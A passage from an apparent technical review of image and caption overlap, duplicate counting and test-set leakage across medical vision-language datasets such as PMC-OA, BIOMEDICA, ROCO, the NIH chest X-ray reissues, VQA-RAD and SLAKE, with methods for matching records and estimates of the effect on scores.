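| ROCO, ROCOv2, MedICaT, PMC-15M, PMC-OA, Open-PMC, MedPMC | BIOMEDICA | Probably nearly all, counted by figure | BIOMEDICA has a later harvest and no subject filter |

The last row is an inference that nobody seems to have checked image by image. Articles may have left the subset between harvests, and the teams' programs may have failed on different files. A later harvest can also be smaller. PMC-OA's came three months after PMC-15M's but covered 2.5 million articles, compared with over 3 million.

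Even when two datasets draw on the same articles, their image filters can keep one from containing all of the other. Lin and colleagues describe MedICaT as an extension of ROCO, but only about a quarter of MedICaT's 217,060 figures, or 54,000, are not compound. Unless many ROCO images are compound, MedICaT cannot contain more than about two thirds of ROCO. Open-PMC may not contain all of PMC-OA either. Both pipelines select by keyword and use the same kind of classifier, but the PMC-OA pipeline classifies whole figures before splitting them into panels, while the Open-PMC pipeline classifies only the panels.

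ROCOv2 also moved images between splits, much as COCO did in 2017. Its validation and test images come from 21,545 pictures published in 2021 and 2022 that earlier competitions had not used, so the ROCO images must be in its training split, including any from ROCO's test split. ROCO's test split has 8,176 radiology images, and about 3,400 of them are now training images in ROCOv2 if the licence filter kept the same proportion of them as of the others. Training on ROCOv2 and testing on ROCO would be full leakage for these images, because their captions come with them.

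PMC-VQA, a set of questions about medical images, similarly overlaps with PMC-OA. Its makers gave ChatGPT the captions of about 381,000 PMC-OA figures, asked for five question-answer pairs per caption, and filtered the results to 226,946 questions about 149,075 images. A model trained on PMC-OA may therefore have been trained on a PMC-VQA test image and the caption its answer came from, though not on the question itself. The number of starting figures matches PMC-OA's count before its figures were cut into panels, so PMC-VQA apparently shows whole figures where PMC-OA has panels. A search for identical files would then find little overlap, even though all of PMC-VQA's figures are also in PMC-OA.

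Some specialized corpora draw on larger ones. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* describes a set of instructions, each about several images, built entirely from MedPMC's first release. *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026) describes a corpus of eye images that began with 24,781 articles selected from BIOMEDICA. Its makers took some of the data directly from the articles' PDFs, so its copy of a picture may differ from the file in BIOMEDICA.

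### Article, figure, panel and caption

Two records can come from the same article, show the same figure, show the same panel, or have the same caption text. The measured overlap between two corpora can differ greatly depending on which of these counts as a match.

A dental figure in a dataset that MedPMC released on Hugging Face shows how overlap can be hard to detect. The figure has two photographs of a patient's teeth and a panoramic X-ray, all under one caption. A corpus of individual panels might contain only the X-ray, with just the part of the caption that describes it. Both entries would come from the same figure in the same article, but their image files and captions would differ. A perceptual hash of the whole figure would not help much in matching them, because the X-ray occupies only part of the figure.

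Two corpora of panels can also differ because they use different panel detectors. PMC-OA used a detector trained on 2,069 hand-marked figures from MedICaT. Open-PMC-18M used one trained on 500,000 artificial compound figures, which a program had assembled so that the position of each panel was known. The Open-PMC-18M paper reports F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) on figures from ImageCLEF 2016, a standard test of panel cutting. A detector trained on MedICaT scored 64.9%, and the paper's own detector scored 73.6%. Both detectors make many mistakes, and probably often cut the same figure in different places.

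Captions are no more reliable for finding overlap. PMC-OA pairs 1.0 million panels with their own part of the caption and 0.64 million with the full caption, because the program could not always split the text. Open-PMC-18M gives every panel the full caption, so the same panel can have different captions in the two datasets. Checking whether one caption contains the other, as in DatologyAI's filter for test questions, would still reveal a shared origin, but very short sub-captions such as "CT scan" match too many unrelated figures.

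### Matching by identifier

Because these corpora share a source, an auditor can skip most of the image search by matching articles first. PubMed Central gives each article a number beginning with "PMC", while PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, uses its own numbers. BIOMEDICA lists the PubMed number, image file name and image hash for each record. MedPMC combines the PMC number and file name in one identifier, such as PMC4067800_CCD-5-272-g001 for the dental figure.

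The auditor first converts all article identifiers to one type, which is easier for Open-PMC because its makers recorded both types, and finds the articles that occur in both corpora. Within each shared article, the auditor then matches figures by file name, or by the number in the caption if the file names differ. The article's XML links file names to captions, since each figure entry contains both. A file name ending such as "g001" probably means the first figure, and the XML can confirm this.

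The last step is to compare the images. If both records contain whole figures, a perceptual hash is usually enough. If one contains only a panel, the auditor can search the whole figure for a region that resembles it at any scale, or split the whole figure into panels with the same detector and compare those. The sub-caption gives a further check.

Checking ROCOv2's 79,789 images against all of BIOMEDICA would take about 1.9 trillion comparisons. Matching by article first reduces this to roughly 390,000, because BIOMEDICA has 4.9 images per article on average. With so few candidates, the auditor can compare each pair slowly and carefully. Matching by article also prevents most of the false matches that occur when scans of different patients look alike, as in the search for SLAKE's radiology images in PMC-OA. Neighbouring images in one article, such as two slices of the same CT scan, can still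 be confused, so the figure number needs to match as well.

Matching identifiers will miss an image that appears in two articles, for instance when a review reproduces a figure from an earlier study. A duplicate finder run on ROCOv2's candidate images removed 2,056, which is 1.1% of them if it ran before the licence filter and 1.7% if it ran after. Some of these may have been repeats across articles. A corpus may also lack usable identifiers. *BIOMEDICA*'s comparison of the datasets lists no metadata fields for PMC-OA, which would leave an auditor with only the file names, captions and images. An image search is therefore still necessary for images that cannot be matched by identifier.

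*A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026) describes a set of 86,893 PubMed Central images, with a SHA-256 checksum for each file in the release. A checksum can confirm that a download is intact, but it changes completely if a single byte changes, so a resized or recompressed copy of an image will not match. The paper keeps training and test data apart by splitting the set by article, so that no article contributes images to both.

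### What double-counting does in training

A developer who combines several of these corpora will include many pairs twice. This could matter in contrastive training, because if both copies of a pair land in the same batch, training pushes each image away from the other copy's caption, which is identical to its own.

To see how often this happens, suppose that k pairs appear twice in a pool of M entries and that the developer draws batches of N at random. The first copy of a given pair is in the batch with probability N/M, and so is the second. Both are there with a probability of about N²/M². The expected number of repeated pairs in a batch is therefore

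k × N² / M²

Together, BIOMEDICA's 24 million pairs and PMC-OA's 1.6 million make a pool of 25.6 million. If every PMC-OA pair repeated one in BIOMEDICA, a batch of 4,096, the size Metzger used, would contain on average 1.6 million × (4,096 / 25.6 million)², or about 0.04, repeated pairs, which is roughly one every 24 batches.

The damage in an affected batch is also small. The loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct caption. Two identical captions must get equal probabilities, so the correct one gets at most one half and the loss cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69. A batch of 4,096 pairs has 8,192 loss terms, one for each image and one for each caption, and the duplicate affects only four of them, those for two images and two captions.

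Cutting figures into panels produces more conflicts of this kind than combining corpora does. Open-PMC-18M has 18 million panels from at most 6 million figures, and all panels from one figure have the same caption. If each of 6 million figures had exactly three panels, 18 million pairs of panels would have identical captions. A batch of 2,048, the size its makers used, would contain about 0.23 such pairs on average. The true number must be higher, because an uneven distribution of panels creates more pairs. A batch of 4,096 would contain at least 0.93, more than twenty times as many as in the PMC-OA example, though still few compared with 8,192 terms.

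These estimates assume thorough shuffling. If a developer stores a corpus article by article and streams it with little shuffling, panels from one figure will appear in the same batch far more often.

Double-counting has a larger effect on the weight of the repeated images. In the pool of 25.6 million, the repeated pairs make up 6.7% of the distinct items but 12.5% of the training examples. PMC-OA's panels average about four per figure, so if they are added to BIOMEDICA, the model trains on each figure in PMC-OA about five times, once whole and about four times in part. This extra weight may be useful for a medical model because it reduces the share of plots and charts, but the developer should choose it deliberately and should not count the 1.6 million panels as new medical material.

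### Excluding test images

Leakage poses the greatest risk to scores when a benchmark comes from the same archive as the training corpus. Lin and colleagues tested PMC-CLIP, a model trained on PMC-OA, on 2,000 image-caption pairs from ROCO's test split. It ranked the right caption first for 31.4% of the images and in the top ten for 71.9%. The best earlier model in their comparison, which was trained partly on ROCO's training split, reached 23.5% and 62.1%.

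*PMC-CLIP* reports that its authors "explicitly conducted duplication" between their data and ROCO, which presumably means deduplication, and that their dataset contains no ROCO data. They repeat this on the project page, but they do not say how they searched, how many matches they found or whether they removed images or whole articles. Their panel detector may have trimmed the margins of single-panel figures, in which case an exact comparison would miss copies of ROCO images. Even if they removed every copy, other figures from the same articles could remain. A case report often shows one patient's scans in several figures with similar captions, so a model trained on two of them has an advantage when tested on the third.

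Lin and colleagues also compared training corpora, but their results reveal little about leakage. Their model scored 12.3% when trained on ROCO and 31.4% when trained on PMC-OA, which is about twenty times larger. The rows for ROCO and MedICaT contain identical numbers, including a size of 173,000 that matches neither dataset, so at least one row must be wrong.

PMC-CLIP's poor retrieval results in *BIOMEDICA* seem more likely to come from a fault in how the test loaded or prepared the model than from leakage. On about 7,000 image-caption pairs from Flickr, PMC-CLIP ranked the right caption first 0.03% of the time and in the top 100 1.39% of the time, while guessing would put it in the top 100 about 1.4% of the time. A model whose ROCO score came partly from leaked images should still do better than guessing on new ones. A separate model, trained on PMC-OA for the Open-PMC study, performed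 nearly as well as BiomedCLIP on average over three retrieval benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues tested BiomedCLIP's retrieval on 725,739 pairs held out from its own corpus, PMC-15M, or 4.7% of the total. The model ranked the right match first for over 56% of them. The main text does not state whether they split the corpus by article or by figure. If they chose figures at random, then for a test figure from an article with five figures, the chance that the other four were also held out is about five in a million. Nearly every test figure would then have had other figures from its article in the training data. The main text also does not describe any search of the training data for images from BiomedCLIP's other benchmarks.

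*BIOMEDICA* does not use BiomedCLIP's retrieval test. Its corpus probably contains nearly all of the test pairs, which could not be identified and removed because the Microsoft team had not released PMC-15M. The paper uses the Flickr pairs instead. These do not come from PubMed Central, but training started from OpenCLIP, which had already been trained on web data that may include Flickr photographs. The main text does not describe removing test images for the other 39 tasks, which test classification. Most of those images did not come from PubMed Central, but articles that use a public dataset often print a few examples from it.

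Open-PMC's creators do not mention excluding test images. In the Open-PMC-18M paper, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues call their benchmarks external and "non-PMC", but their appendix says that one of them, a collection of microscope images of tissue called Quilt-1M, includes pairs from PubMed's open-access articles. Most of Quilt-1M comes from YouTube videos, so the leaked share may be small, but they do not say where the 13,559 test pairs came from. They also trained the panel detector on artificial figures made with images from several of their classification benchmarks. This probably did not affect the scores, because the detector only cuts figures and the vision-language model never trained on the artificial ones.

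Metzger searched the PubMed Central figures for test images and removed 0.4% of the figures, but the search covered only DataComp's benchmarks. These are mostly general. They include two tests of recognizing cancer in lymph-node tissue, but not ROCO or the usual medical question sets. Metzger's model improved most on the two tissue tests, from 40.6% to 60.0% on one and from 39.7% to 71.2% on the other, and Metzger suggests that the many tissue images in PubMed Central may explain this. However, each test has only two possible answers, so the starting scores were worse than guessing and little can be concluded from the gains.

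Excluding whole articles is a more careful approach. *Beyond Captions* describes a corpus built from BIOMEDICA, from which the developers removed every record whose article also supplied an image to a cleaned version of PMC-VQA's test set. This removed panels, whole figures and neighbouring figures without any image comparison, and reduced the corpus only from 19.45 million to 19.44 million samples. For the other benchmarks with images, the developers checked for exact image matches and found none, but this test is weaker because it would miss cropped or resized copies.

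The same experiments give a rough idea of how much a model gains from seeing the test articles in training. The developers also trained models on all of raw BIOMEDICA, apparently including those articles, since the run used the corpus's full 13.65 billion tokens. On the PMC-VQA test, a four-billion-parameter model scored 62.90% after training on the raw corpus, 62.75% after training on the cleaned one, and 61.40% without either. A two-billion-parameter model scored 59.00%, 59.30%, and 56.45%, respectively. Both corpora improved the scores, and keeping the test articles gave no visible advantage.

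The two corpora differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leakage. The cleaned corpus includes passages from the articles and leaves out poor text, which could have compensated for losing the test articles. The models also trained for only one pass over the data, and on captions rather than PMC-VQA's questions. A model trained for many passes, or on questions already written about these figures, could gain more from leakage.

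## Chest X-ray, colonoscopy and pathology sets reissued inside other sets

Hospital image sets overlap for a different reason than corpora from PubMed Central. Because expert labels are expensive and public images are free, radiologists who want a better dataset often relabel an existing one. The same images then circulate under a new name, and developers may assume they came from another hospital.

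### Three chest X-ray sets from one hospital

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. A program had extracted the labels for 14 findings from radiology reports and made many errors. Radiologists later relabelled parts of the set.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) used some of these X-rays for a 2018 competition in detecting pneumonia. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, describe how they chose 30,000 of them. Half had labels suggestive of pneumonia, a quarter were labelled "no findings", and a quarter had other labels. Eighteen radiologists then drew boxes around suspicious areas. The team also gave every image a new random identifier and converted it to DICOM, the file format hospitals use.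 Comparing file names, formats or labels would therefore not reveal the overlap, but the team published a list that maps the new identifiers to the NIH ones.

The SIIM-ACR set comes from a 2019 competition to detect pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall. Applied Radiology's *ACR/SIIM/STR sponsor machine learning challenge for pneumothorax detection* announced that the competition would use new annotations on the public NIH X-rays, and *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) also describes the set as derived from the NIH collection. A common version has 12,047 images, and radiologists outlined the pneumothorax in about 22% of them.

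Every image in the RSNA and SIIM-ACR sets also appears in the NIH's ChestX-ray14, so both have a containment of 1 in it. RSNA includes 27% of the ChestX-ray14 images and SIIM-ACR includes 11%. The two sets probably overlap with each other too. If they were selected independently, about 3,200 of the SIIM-ACR images would also be in RSNA.

### Models that trained on the NIH images

In *CXR-CLIP*, You, Gu and colleagues (2023) trained a vision-language model on X-rays from several collections and tested it on RSNA and SIIM-ACR as "external" datasets. ChestX-ray14 has labels but no reports, so they turned its labels into sentences. A SIIM-ACR test image that leaked through ChestX-ray14 could therefore have appeared in training with a sentence stating that the patient had a pneumothorax, which would in effect leak the test label along with the image.

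The training set had 89,696 NIH images and the validation set had 22,423, which together are all but one of the images in the release. If the split was random, about 80% of the RSNA and SIIM-ACR test images were in the training data, or some 3,200 of 4,003 for RSNA and 1,450 of 1,807 for SIIM-ACR. The rest were in the validation data, which determined when training stopped. The paper's main text does not mention the overlap.

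You et al. also trained models without the NIH images, so their results give some idea of how much the exposure affected scores. The table shows how the scores changed when they added these images. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, on a scale of 0 to 100. VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese set with no NIH images, serves as a comparison.

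| Test set | ResNet-50, zero-shot | ResNet-50, after training on the test set's own training labels | Swin-Tiny, zero-shot | Swin-Tiny, after training on the test set's own training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (clean) | −4.9 | −1.1 | −3.8 | +2.3 |
| RSNA | +0.1 | +0.4 | −4.4 | +1.0 |
| SIIM-ACR | −1.2 | +2.1 | +3.5 | +2.8 |

Results on SIIM-ACR were better than on the clean set in all four comparisons, while results on RSNA were better with one image encoder and worse with the other. The SIIM-ACR result is consistent with leakage helping, but the NIH data also contain many labelled examples of pneumothorax, which would help a model on new patients as well. VinDr-CXR tests 18 findings at once, so it is a rough control. You et al. could have separated the two effects by removing only the test images from the NIH data and retraining.

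Exposure without labels had no obvious benefit in another case. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) presents RAD-DINO, an image encoder that learns from X-rays alone and can be used in a vision-language model. Its developers trained it on 838,336 X-rays, including the entire NIH release, and tested it on RSNA as an external dataset. RAD-DINO outperformed its rivals on average on VinDr-CXR but only matched the best of them on RSNA, even though its training data included every RSNA image. The developers suggest that public datasets contain so many pneumonia-like images that all the models learn this task well. Exposure may still have helped, because RAD-DINO's score on RSNA without it is unknown.

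Holding out a test split does not prevent leakage if the same images enter the training data through another dataset. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) describes a model that generates X-rays from text. Its developers trained it on 10,675 SIIM-ACR images and reserved the other 1,372 to test pneumothorax outlining. But they also trained it on all 112,120 NIH images, which include those 1,372. They ran a further test on a separate pneumothorax set, which this overlap does not affect.

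The pneumothorax classifier in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) has a similar problem. The paper trained it on several collections, including ChestX-ray14, and tested it on all the SIIM-ACR images with a pneumothorax. Each collection was split by patient, but this prevents leakage only within a collection. A SIIM-ACR image was unseen only if its original was in the held-out part of ChestX-ray14.

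### When a relabelled set passes for a new hospital

The shared origin also affects what a test result means, even when few or no test images were in the training data. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained an image model on X-rays from NIH and Stanford's hospital, then tested it on RSNA as a "held-out hospital". The RSNA images all came from NIH. The paper describes the set as compiled from multiple institutions, but it was the radiologists who labelled the images who came from 16 institutions. The model's AUC on RSNA rose from 0.67 to 0.78 with the additional training. This may be a real improvement, but it is not evidence that the model works at a third hospital. If Bouaziz and Chebouba picked their 26,454 NIH training images at random, these also included about a quarter of the RSNA images.

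Their RSNA test set apparently counts some X-rays more than once. It has 9,555 positive and 20,672 negative cases, a total of 30,227, but the whole collection has only 30,000 images and the public labelled part has 26,684. This is probably because the label file has one row for each box marking a suspicious area, so an X-ray with suspicious areas in both lungs counts as two positive cases. About 3,500 of the positive cases would then be repeats, and patients with more extensive disease would count more in the score.

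Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, found that two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, answered "no" for all 432 X-rays labelled as showing a pneumothorax in a sample from ChestX-ray14. The models also detected none of 432 positive cases from SIIM-ACR, which Kale and Bajwa call "an independent dataset". The second test rules out wrong labels as the explanation, because radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, but it does not show that the models would fail on another hospital's X-rays. Some images may be in both samples. The second sample contains about 16% of SIIM-ACR's roughly 2,670 positive images, so the two samples would share at most about 70 images on average.

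*Distribution-Based Masked Medical Vision-Language Model Using Structured Reports* (2025) describes a model pre-trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and evaluated on RSNA, SIIM-ACR and ChestX-ray14, among others. These three sets all draw on the same NIH images. The pre-training data did not include those images, so there is no leakage from that stage, but good results on the three sets are weaker evidence than good results on X-rays from three hospitals would be.

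This kind of overlap also inflates the size of training corpora. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration*, report training on 1,005,733 "unique" X-rays from 13 datasets, including all of ChestX-ray14 and 18,499 images listed under SIIM-ACR. Without the SIIM-ACR images, the total is 987,234. The overlap did not leak test images, because they did not test on RSNA or SIIM-ACR and kept the test splits of the benchmarks they did use out of training.

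Developers can avoid the problem if they know where a benchmark came from. *GLINT* (2026) describes a model trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on benchmarks including MS-CXR, which was built from the same collection. Its developers first removed the MS-CXR test images from the training data. Anyone who trains on ChestX-ray14 can take the same step using RSNA's published list of identifiers.

### Two images of one patient

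Removing test images from the training data does not prevent leakage if other X-rays of the same patients remain. Two X-rays of one patient show the same ribs and heart, perhaps the same pacemaker, and often the same disease. A model that has learned to associate these features with a diagnosis can diagnose the test image correctly by recognizing the patient. Searches for copies will miss most of this patient-level leakage because the X-rays are different images.

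The 30,000 RSNA images come from 12,274 patients, one of whom has 75 images. If an evaluator randomly assigns 70% of the images to training, and a patient with two X-rays has one in the test set, the other has a 70% chance of being in the training set. For a test image from a patient with five X-rays, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%.

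The remedy is to put all of a patient's images on the same side of the split. According to *ChestNet* (2018), the official NIH split does this, with 80% of patients for training and 20% for testing. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) reports that some patients appeared on both sides of the published split of a different set of 5,856 X-rays. The paper merges the two parts and divides them again by patient.

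Splitting by patient is harder for a reissued set if its makers replaced the identifiers. RSNA has a new identifier for each examination, so a split by RSNA identifier is a split by image. The RAD-DINO paper reports 26,684 subjects for 26,684 RSNA images, which suggests that its developers treated the new identifiers as patient identifiers. GLINT's developers, however, split RSNA by patient.

A developer can use both sets together by training on the official NIH training patients and testing only on the RSNA images that the published list traces to official NIH test patients. This keeps copies of training images, and other X-rays of the training patients, out of the test set. Roughly 6,000 RSNA images would remain for testing if RSNA drew at the same rate from both parts of the NIH split.

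### Repackaged COVID-19 data

Many such collections appeared within a few months during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a 2021 review of models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images, Roberts and colleagues described "Frankenstein datasets", which people assemble from other datasets and redistribute under a new name. They warned that developers could train on one and test on another without realizing that both contained the same images.

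Some of the information needed to avoid such repeats was available. *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020) lists both RSNA and a set of about 18,000 X-rays, relabelled by Google, as subsets of the NIH collection. *Predicting COVID-19 Pneumonia Severity on Chest X-ray with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a model pre-trained on seven public datasets, including ChestX-ray8 (an earlier version of the NIH set), Google's relabelled subset and RSNA. One X-ray could therefore appear three times in the pre-training data, possibly with conflicting labels. None of the seven sets contained COVID-19 cases, so the repeats could distort the pre-training but did not leak the COVID-19 test images.

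### Colonoscopy images counted twice

Test sets can also overlap with each other. In *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much a short caption helps models outline polyps in colonoscopy images. They first checked the benchmarks for repeated images.

They shrank each image to a grey thumbnail of 64 × 64 pixels and computed the correlation between the thumbnails of two images. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness values of pixel i in the two thumbnails, and ā and b̄ are the averages, then

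correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

The value is 1 if the two thumbnails have the same pattern of light and dark, even if one is brighter or has more contrast. Pairs above 0.98 counted as identical or nearly identical. The check needs no trained model and tolerates resizing and recompression, but it would usually miss cropped, rotated or flipped copies.

Only one of the 681 colonoscopy test images nearly duplicated a training image, but 55 of the 60 test images in CVC-300 were also in CVC-ColonDB, another of the five test sets. Researchers use both sets to test how well a model works on images from unfamiliar hospitals. When they pool the five sets, these 55 images are counted twice, so they make up 16% of the test items but only 8.8% of the distinct images. When they average the five scores instead, the 55 images get about 21% of the weight.

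Nataraj and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 55 copies from CVC-300. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two areas, on a scale of 0 to 100. Their figures imply that the pooled score of the published model they examined fell from 77.2 to about 76.8, so the model must have scored about 82 on the duplicated pictures, which were easier than average. The benefit of the caption fell only from 14.0 to 13.9 points.

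The share of the benefit that remained when the model got the caption of a different image changed more, falling from 39.7% to 34.9%. This change is well within the statistical uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the original figure was 27% to 51%.

Many colonoscopy images are frames from the same video, so they are not independent even when they are not copies. Resampling single images had treated each frame as a separate test case, which made the interval for the same figure far too narrow. When Nataraj and colleagues resampled whole video sequences instead, the interval widened to between 5% and 59%.

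### Ultrasound images on both sides of a split

The same check found leakage in BUSI, a set of 780 breast ultrasound images. Of its 78 test images, 20 nearly duplicated a training or validation image, probably one from the same patient. This leakage rate of up to 26% is higher than the rate OpenAI found for Country211. The rate of patient-level leakage may be higher still, because the check would miss scans of one breast from different angles, which would not reach a correlation of 0.98.

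The effect on BUSI results is hard to determine because so few images remain. Fifteen of the 20 leaked images showed a lesion, and removing them left 50 lesion images. The benefit of the caption fell from 10.6 to 10.1 points, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 15. The share of that benefit that came from the word for the lesion's size fell from 31% to 20%, but the interval for the second figure ran from −53% to 63%. These changes concern the caption's benefit, so they do not measure how much leakage raised the Dice score itself. At a leakage rate of 26%, a model that scored 10 points higher on leaked images than on clean ones would gain 2.6 points overall.

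Nataraj and colleagues found no patients shared between the test images and the rest of QaTa-COV19, the chest X-ray set in the study. However, about 41% of the training images have no patient identifier, so some could still show test patients.

### Quilt-1M and its mixed sources

Quilt-1M, which Ikezogwo and colleagues released in 2023, openly combines new and existing material in about a million pathology image-text pairs. Most of the pairs come from YouTube teaching videos in which pathologists talk while moving across a tissue slide, and the rest come from Twitter, research articles and LAION. The researchers reported that the video-derived part did not overlap with existing open pathology data, which was their reason for merging the sources.

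That statement does not cover overlap among the added sources. A pathologist may tweet a figure from an article, and a web crawl may pick up the same picture. The parts from Twitter, articles and LAION could therefore share images even if the videos are entirely new.

A held-out part of the collection is also used to test how well models match images with their descriptions. If the video pairs were split at random instead of by whole video, near-duplicates would end up in both the training and test data, because two frames taken seconds apart may show the same tissue with almost the same commentary. A random split of X-rays can likewise put images of one patient on both sides.

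Ikezogwo and colleagues also tested their model on ARCH, a set of pathology images with captions. ARCH's pairs come from textbooks and PubMed articles, and Quilt-1M's training data also comes partly from articles, so the two sets may share images.

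## VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two radiology tests checked for overlap

Developers of medical vision-language models often report scores on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two small tests of radiology images with questions and short answers. Both took their images from public archives, so a training corpus can contain the same scans under another name, as happened with the NIH chest X-rays. Researchers have checked both tests for this overlap. One study found 188 shared images, and removing them from training made no difference to the score. Another found close matches for a fifth of the test images, but almost none were copies.

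### Where the images come from

Lau, Gayen and colleagues built VQA-RAD from MedPix, the US National Library of Medicine's open archive of radiology teaching cases (*A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, 2018). They took 315 images, one per case, so that each shows a different patient. The set has 104 head scans, 107 chest X-rays and 104 abdominal CT scans. Fifteen medical trainees wrote the questions and answers and could read MedPix's caption for each image while they worked.

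SLAKE has 642 images and about 7,000 questions in English, with a similar number in Chinese. *Free Form Medical Visual Question Answering in Radiology* (2024) traces the images to three public datasets: the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a collection of CT and MRI scans on which experts outlined organs and tumours; ChestX-ray8, the earlier version of the NIH collection; and a set of abdominal scans. SLAKE's 179 X-rays are therefore NIH images, like those in RSNA and SIIM-ACR, and were presumably in the training data of any model trained on the whole NIH release, such as RAD-DINO.

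The 500 test images of VQA-Med 2019 also come from MedPix, according to *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) found that four of them are also in VQA-RAD and removed them. Like the reissued NIH sets, the two tests are not fully independent.

### VQA-RAD's split by question

Lau and colleagues made the VQA-RAD test set by drawing 300 questions at random and adding 151 paraphrases of them. All other questions became training data. Images have about ten questions each on average, so nearly every test image also has questions in the training set. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), a Google paper, also reports that the training and test sets of the original release share images.

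The leak can include the answers too. Besides paraphrasing questions, the trainees wrote 1,267 "framed" versions, which put a question into a fixed template and keep its answer. None of these are in the test set. Some developers train on 1,797 questions without the framed versions, and others add all 1,267 for a total of 3,064. If the trainees framed test questions as often as the rest, about five in six of the 300 original test questions have a framed version, with the same answer, in the larger training set.

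This affects only models fine-tuned on VQA-RAD. The Google researchers did not fine-tune their model on it, and they re-split the dataset so that no image appears in more than one part. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses an image-level split from another Google paper, with 103 training, 92 validation and 99 test images. Scores on such splits are not comparable with the many published scores on the official split.

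### The 188 shared images

Xu, Liu and colleagues at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University tested whether it matters if a model has seen VQA-RAD's images in pre-training (*Multi-modal Pre-training for Medical Vision-language Understanding and Generation*, 2023). They built a dataset called RGC from 18,434 captioned images, which they selected and cleaned by hand from MedPix. They pre-trained a model on about 17,000 of the pairs by hiding some words in each caption and having the model predict them. Then they fine-tuned it on VQA-RAD's training questions.

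RGC and VQA-RAD shared 188 images, 60% of VQA-RAD's 315. Xu, Liu and colleagues removed these from RGC and repeated the experiment. The table shows the new result and the results for other pre-training corpora.

| Pre-training corpus | Image-caption pairs | Accuracy on VQA-RAD | Accuracy on SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.28% | 79.74% |
| RGC | About 17,000 | 69.77% | 81.50% |
| RGC without the 188 shared images | Slightly fewer | 69.80% | Not reported |
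| MedPix before cleaning | About 38,000 | 69.53% | 81.54% |
| ROCO | About 65,000 | 70.31% | 82.16% |

The difference of 0.03 points is far smaller than the standard deviations across training runs, which were 0.66 and 0.84 points. With 10 runs in one group and 30 in the other, the experiment could have detected an effect of about half a point, or roughly two of the 451 test questions. Seeing the images in pre-training therefore had almost no effect on this model's score.

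That result is weak evidence about leakage in general, because fine-tuning on the official training set showed both versions of the model nearly all of VQA-RAD's images, with questions and answers. The experiment therefore compared models that had seen the test images in both pre-training and fine-tuning with models that had seen them only in fine-tuning. Xu, Liu and colleagues make the same point, but only to argue that the overlap does not affect their comparison of pre-training methods. To measure the effect of exposure, they would have had to split VQA-RAD by image and keep the test images out of both stages.

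Leaked images also raise a score less when a model makes little use of the images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a model that had learned medical reasoning from text alone. It answered 63% of VQA-RAD's questions correctly with the images and 51% when every image was blank. Other models depend more on the images. The models that *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) tested without images scored between 11.5% and 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE.

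The table also gives some evidence that training on other MedPix images gives a model little advantage on VQA-RAD. Such an advantage should make RGC do better relative to ROCO on VQA-RAD than on SLAKE, but RGC trails ROCO, whose images come from journal articles, by similar margins on both tests (0.54 points on VQA-RAD and 0.66 on SLAKE). Training on uncleaned MedPix, which probably contains nearly all of VQA-RAD's images, did no better than training on RGC, even though the trainees read MedPix's captions while writing the test's answers.

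### Searching 1.85 million figures for SLAKE's images

SLAKE's official split is by image, so it avoids VQA-RAD's main problem. In their June 2026 audit, Xu, Wu and Ryu instead checked whether the 96 images in SLAKE's English test set appeared in pre-training data. They searched a version of PMC-OA with 1,848,719 figures from journal articles. They also ran text-side tests on the models.

The image search used two encoders from SigLIP, a family of models trained, like CLIP, to match web images with text. The smaller encoder, B-16, represents an image as 768 numbers, and the larger, SO400M, as 1,152. For each test image, the search found the nearest PMC-OA figure by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

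To set the threshold, they drew 5,000 PMC-OA images, found each one's nearest neighbour among the remaining figures, and chose the distance that only the closest 1% fell below. This distance was 0.0180 for B-16 and 0.0154 for SO400M, so a match needed a similarity of at least 0.982 or 0.985, respectively. These limits are about as strict as the 0.98 that Ramos and colleagues required for an exact copy, though the embeddings come from different models.

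| Images searched for | Counted in | Flagged by B-16 | Flagged by SO400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE test set | 96 images | 19 (19.8%) | 4 (4.2%) |
| VQA-RAD test set | 451 questions | 22 (4.88%) | 4 (0.89%) |
| Paintings | 2,000 images | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,000 images | 0 | 0 |

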